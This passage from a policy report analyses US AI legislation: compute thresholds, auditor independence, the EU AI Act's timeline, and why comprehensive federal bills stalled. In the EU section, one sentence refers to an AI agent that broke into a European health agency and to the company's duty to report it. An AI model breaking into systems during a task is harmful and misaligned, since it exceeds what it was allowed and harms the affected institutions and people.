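Narrow bills and comprehensive statutes both must define which models are dangerous enough to cover, and most rely on training computation. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate has continued since October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer could now use about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4 percent as many, to match the performance that required 10^26 then.

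That estimate is uncertain. The researchers' plausible range for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months, and with a 14-month halving time the developer would still need about 15 percent of the original computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement appeared only in large models, while small ones had improved far more slowly. Efficiency gains may therefore help a well-funded laboratory just below the threshold much more than a small team.

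DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is an existing example of the problem. Its published size and training data imply that training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. DeepSeek used it to build R1, which matched OpenAI's leading public reasoning model on several mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. Neither model was necessarily dangerous, but a law with this threshold would not have covered either.

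A fixed threshold can also become too broad as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Some will probably be routine products by then. This is a reasonable argument for letting officials raise the threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does, but not for forbidding them to lower it. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would at least recommend changes to the key definitions every year from 2028.

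*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that need closer attention. That seems right, since tests can then show which of those models deserve the heaviest duties. Officials would still need a way to cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

### Auditors whose clients pay them

Many of the proposals also rely on outside auditors, and the July FRONTIER Act would let developers hire their own. Even an auditor whose fee can't depend on the result has a reason to please a client that might hire it again.

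The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, found that auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it.

For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

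The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than catastrophic risk. An inspector can measure the smoke again, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a virus. An IVO would therefore have more room to be lenient, and the government would find it harder to prove that the IVO had been lenient.

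Trahan's November revision adopts part of the Gujarat system by letting the government assign evaluators. The July bill already has a version of Gujarat's repeated measurements, since the under secretary can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. These assessments would work best if the under secretary ordered them at random and gave them to a different IVO. A central fund is still missing, and Congress could pay for one with a fee on the largest developers.

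The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. Those reports would be useful but would reveal a problem only after developers had come to rely on lenient assessors.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the comprehensive statute that Congress lacks. Its AI Act became law in 2024, three years after the European Commission proposed it. The act bans a few practices, regulates high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Its main parts take effect at different times:

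| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| December 2, 2027, delayed from August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028, delayed from August 2027 | Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

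The Commission proposed the delays in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026.

The law's part on general-purpose models resembles a narrow accountability bill. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model caused. If the agent had broken into a European health agency, the company might have had to report it within that time, though it could have disputed whether the breach was serious.

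The EU has also dealt better with thresholds and fines, two weaknesses in the American bills. Its threshold for the strictest duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, and the Commission can change it or apply those duties to a model below it. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, so larger companies can be fined more. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

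The European experience weakens the claim that a comprehensive law must neglect frontier models. The original 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, but legislators added one during negotiations, and it took effect on schedule. The delays support the House task force's advice to legislate in increments, because regulators have struggled most with the broad rules on high-risk uses, which depend on detailed standards for many different products.

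A similar delay could do more damage in the United States. If Congress immediately blocked state laws on hiring software, but its own rules could not take effect until technical standards were ready, job applicants could go for years without state or federal protection.

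## Why comprehensive bills have stalled

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of AI bills since 2017, but none of the comprehensive ones has become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted fewer than 30 enacted AI bills by May 2025, and nearly half were provisions in defense or spending acts. Most of the laws it describes direct federal agencies to fund research, train staff or keep an inventory of the AI they use. None of them gives an agency broad power to regulate how companies develop or use AI.

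Trackers define an AI bill differently, so their counts for a single Congress vary. Salon (2023) found nearly 70 bills touching on AI by June 2023, five months into the 118th Congress. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted four AI laws in 2024. For the 119th Congress, the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* cited a tally of 22 bills by mid-June 2025, while Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* reported 145 by February 2026.

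| Congress | AI bills introduced | AI laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 118th (2023 to 2025) | Nearly 70 by June 2023 | 4 in 2024 |
| 119th (2025 to 2027) | 145 by February 2026 | 1 by February 2026 |

Only one of the 145 bills became law, but most bills on any subject fail. Rogers (2025) found that the 118th Congress passed 3.3 percent of its bills. At that rate, about five of the 145 would pass, and the 119th Congress still had ten months left. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 150 AI laws enacted by the states in 2025 alone, against 25 federal ones in the ten years from 2016, but the state total averages only three laws per state.

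The low success rate therefore needs little explanation, but it is more surprising that comprehensive plans with powerful sponsors, including a Senate majority leader, never reached a vote.

### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, is the only law in the table for the current Congress. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, according to Mintz's *Senate Passes AI Deepfake Bill, as Congress Considers AI Legislation* (2025), and only two House members voted against it.

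MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) called deepfakes, especially sexual ones, an "easy target" for lawmakers. The victims are easy to identify and almost nobody defends the people who publish the images. States had also legislated first, enacting over 100 deepfake laws by the time Trump signed the federal one, according to MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes*.

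The act also avoided the usual disputes. It doesn't preempt state laws or give victims a new right to sue. Prosecutors enforce the criminal part, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty to remove images. Because the act covers real photographs as well as fake ones, Congress didn't have to decide which AI systems were dangerous. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and Meta and TikTok supported it.

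The DEFIANCE Act deals with the same harm but would let victims sue. The Senate passed it in January 2026, days after users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused what Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) called a global crisis over deepfakes. As of August, Steptoe listed no House vote on it. The right to sue may explain the delay, but the House also didn't vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act the first time the Senate passed it, so seven months without a vote is weak evidence of that.

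### The 60-vote rule

No comprehensive AI bill has reached the Senate floor, so no senator has filibustered one, though people often blame the filibuster when Congress fails to act. Schumer's group wrote a report instead of a bill. The Great American AI Act stalled in the House, which has no 60-vote requirement.

The rule can still stop or narrow a bill before it reaches a floor vote, though this effect is hard to measure. Leaders rarely give floor time to a bill they expect to fail. Schumer's group knew it would need Republican votes, which is probably part of why it kept to points on which both parties agreed.

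The current Congress got past the Senate's 60-vote rule to pass a law on energy permits. The Senate passed the bill 62–33 in November 2026, and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1 (News From The States, *US House clears bill to streamline federal environmental permitting*, 2026). Trump signed it on December 3 (News From The States, *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews*, 2026). The law shortens environmental reviews and narrows the conditions that trigger the most thorough ones, which many Democrats opposed. Republicans had no more than 53 senators, so at least nine of the 62 votes came from outside the party.

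The permitting law shows that a large, disputed bill could get 60 votes, even in the weeks after an election. That doesn't mean Congress could easily have passed a comprehensive AI statute. The president was willing to sign the permitting law, and it mostly relaxes requirements on companies, while an AI statute would add them.

### Overlapping committees

More than two dozen congressional committees have jurisdiction over AI, according to the Federal Bar Association, and many of them have held hearings on it. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at AI hearings in 2022 and 131 in 2023.

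This explanation fits Schumer's plan best, because his group had to return the work to the committees. A comprehensive bill makes the problem worse, because each added subject can bring in another committee chair who may want changes. Blackburn's draft, for example, would involve both the judiciary and commerce committees.

But overlapping committees don't always stop a bill. The permitting law passed even though separate Senate committees handle environmental reviews and energy. One unwilling chair can be a bigger obstacle than overlapping jurisdiction. The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) noted in August that no federal AI framework had advanced out of committee since the White House published its recommendations in March. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act never formally introduced the full draft, so committees had no chance to dispute jurisdiction over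 it.

### Two privacy bills that failed first

Congress had already failed twice to pass a comprehensive data privacy law. In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53–2. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect and required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm. As a compromise on the two hardest questions, it would have replaced most state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions, and let people sue companies after a two-year wait.

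The compromise failed, and neither chamber voted on the bill. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, said it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

In April 2024 Cantwell tried again with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee. Their draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, would also have preempted most state laws and allowed private lawsuits. This time House Republican leaders objected, especially to the lawsuits, while Californians again objected to losing their state's protections. The sponsors removed a section on civil rights, so civil rights groups withdrew their support. The House committee canceled its markup in June, shortly before it was due to begin.

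Both privacy bills had more powerful support than the Great American AI Act. One won a 53–2 committee vote, and the chairs of both main committees backed the other. Both still failed over preemption and private lawsuits. These disputes predate the debate over frontier models, and better AI rules won't necessarily resolve them.

### The price of preemption

Bills that trade preemption for federal protection run into trouble because each side thinks it is giving up too much.

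Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the Great American AI Act would trade away state protections "for nothing in return". That is an exaggeration, because the draft would have created federal audits that most states don't require. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action liked the audits but still wanted states to lead. His position shows that better federal duties may not persuade people who value the states' freedom to act. NetChoice, by contrast, objected to the audits even though the draft would have given its members relief from state laws.

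Both sides can also accept having no deal. Without one, supporters of the three state frontier laws keep them. Large companies can comply with all three, and Trump's executive order of December 2025 gave them another way to seek relief. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that federal pressure may have limited the number of states enacting AI regulation but had not dramatically reduced the total number of AI laws.

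But preemption can't explain the earlier failures. No state had a frontier AI law when Schumer's group published its roadmap, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework would not have preempted state laws.

### Private lawsuits and liability

Part of Hawley and Blumenthal's framework ran into a dispute over liability. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass their bill denying AI companies Section 230 protection, but Cruz objected.

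Since then, neither side of this argument has won. On Steptoe's August list, the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable for harm, had not moved past introduction. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which would protect developers from lawsuits if they met certain conditions, had not either. The list also includes stalled bills that would let people sue over chatbots, discrimination and grocery prices. But most bills on the list have stalled, whether or not they allow lawsuits.

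Blackburn's draft would probably face the same dispute because it includes a duty of care that individuals could enforce in court. But the Great American AI Act stalled even though it would have given the public no new right to sue developers.

### The president and the race with China

Trump's opposition became much more explicit in September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Roll Call. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police". On the same day, several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch. Republicans who wanted a new AI law therefore had little help from party leaders other than Thune.

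This explains much of the stall in 2026, but not the one in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden favored more regulation. Biden's executive order may have reduced the pressure on Congress in those years. It directed more than 50 agencies to take more than 100 actions on AI, so members could reasonably feel that the government was already acting.

Presidents still do much of the federal government's work on AI. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58 AI-related federal regulations that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. Such actions can be short-lived. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. They can also push Congress to act. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, a legal technology firm sued, and members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the restrictions, according to Tech Policy Press.

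Fear of losing to China is a strong argument against burdening American companies, but it doesn't stop Congress from regulating technology, and it has also been used to argue for legislation. Johnson warned that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge, but none of the main bills before Congress proposed one. Trump had earlier used China to argue for a law, writing in a post quoted by the technology site Built In that if Congress didn't replace the state rules with one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". In April 2024, concern about China also helped Congress pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban.

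Another explanation, from Solender, is that the big bipartisan laws of recent years have tended to follow crises. Congress passed its infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022 after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The AI incidents of 2026 frightened many members but did far less visible damage than either event.

### Industry money

AI companies have greatly increased their lobbying. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

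The companies and their investors have also funded super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which wants a single national standard, started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million that year.

A rival network called Public First supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy group, Public First Action, in February 2026.

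This election money came too late to explain why Schumer's plan or the privacy bills failed. It could have affected the 2026 bills only by worrying sitting members, since the winners of the November election don't take their seats until January. Some members may well have worried, but they would have little reason to admit it.

Industry lobbying probably influenced the privacy bills more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed letting individuals sue under either bill. But the state-law moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the Senate rejected it 99–1. That defeat shows that money alone isn't enough to secure preemption, but it doesn't prove that industry is weak, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

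The industry is also divided, with OpenAI's president and Anthropic funding opposite sides. Much of the industry liked the Great American AI Act, including two technology trade groups that supported it, so critics can't easily blame industry money for stopping it.

Companies may have more influence over what goes into the bills. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13 percent in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37 percent in the current one. The share of academics fell from 26 to 15 percent, and that of government officials from 35 to 10 percent. But a mixed category that includes civil society groups also grew, to 38 percent.

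### Have narrow bills done better?

Breadth alone does not explain why comprehensive bills have stalled, because no narrow accountability bill had become law by December 6, 2026 either. S. 3312, a narrow bill, got through a Senate committee in 2024, further than any comprehensive AI bill has gone, but it expired without a floor vote.

Other AI bills on a single subject have done better, depending on what they ask of companies. This is how far some of them had got by August 2026, according to Steptoe:

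| Bill | What it would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Punish people who publish sexual images without consent; make platforms remove them | Law |
| KIDS Act | Protect children online | Passed House |
| AI for Main Street Act | Help small businesses learn to use AI | Passed House |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Stop companies from punishing workers who report AI dangers | Introduced |
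| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make developers report dangerous events within seven days | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make companies able to shut their AI systems down | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Put safety duties on frontier developers | Introduced |

The bills that advanced protect a sympathetic group or offer help. The four at the bottom regulate how AI companies manage danger, and all four had stalled, although each covers much less than a comprehensive statute. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy was preparing another bill on kill switches, but Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) gave no timetable for a vote. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

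The states provide the best evidence that breadth matters somewhat. State legislatures don't have to settle whether to preempt state law, and most have nothing like the Senate's 60-vote rule, but broad AI laws have struggled there too. Colorado replaced its law before enforcing it. Texas legislators removed most duties on private companies from a sweeping bill before passing it in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The narrow frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois survived, although New York amended its law before it took effect.

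### Which explanations fit the most cases

The table compares the explanations against six comprehensive efforts: Schumer's plan, the Hawley-Blumenthal framework, Blackburn's draft, the Great American AI Act and the two privacy bills. A "clear fit" means the dispute visibly helped stop the effort.

| Rank | Explanation | Clear fit | Partial fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Great American AI Act, both privacy bills | Blackburn |
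| 2 | Private lawsuits and liability | Both privacy bills | Hawley-Blumenthal, Blackburn |
| 3 | Overlapping committees | Schumer | Hawley-Blumenthal, Blackburn, Great American AI Act |
| 4 (tie) | Presidential opposition | None | Blackburn, Great American AI Act |
| 4 (tie) | Industry money | None | Both privacy bills |
| 6 (tie) | Fear of losing to China | None | Great American AI Act |
| 6 (tie) | The 60-vote rule | None | Schumer |

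Six cases are too few for a precise ranking, and some of these judgments are debatable. The method also undercounts pressures that leave no public record, such as a lobbyist's phone call or a leader's private vote count.

The narrow bills strengthen the case for the first explanation. Preemption was a main objection to the FRONTIER Act and part of the Senate leaders' talks, whereas private lawsuits were not central to either. The bills also suggest that presidential opposition matters more than its fourth-place rank implies, because Trump made his September statements while both efforts were still active. Counting cases doesn't measure how strong each obstacle is. Sponsors can't change the president's views, but they can rewrite a preemption clause, as Trahan did in November.
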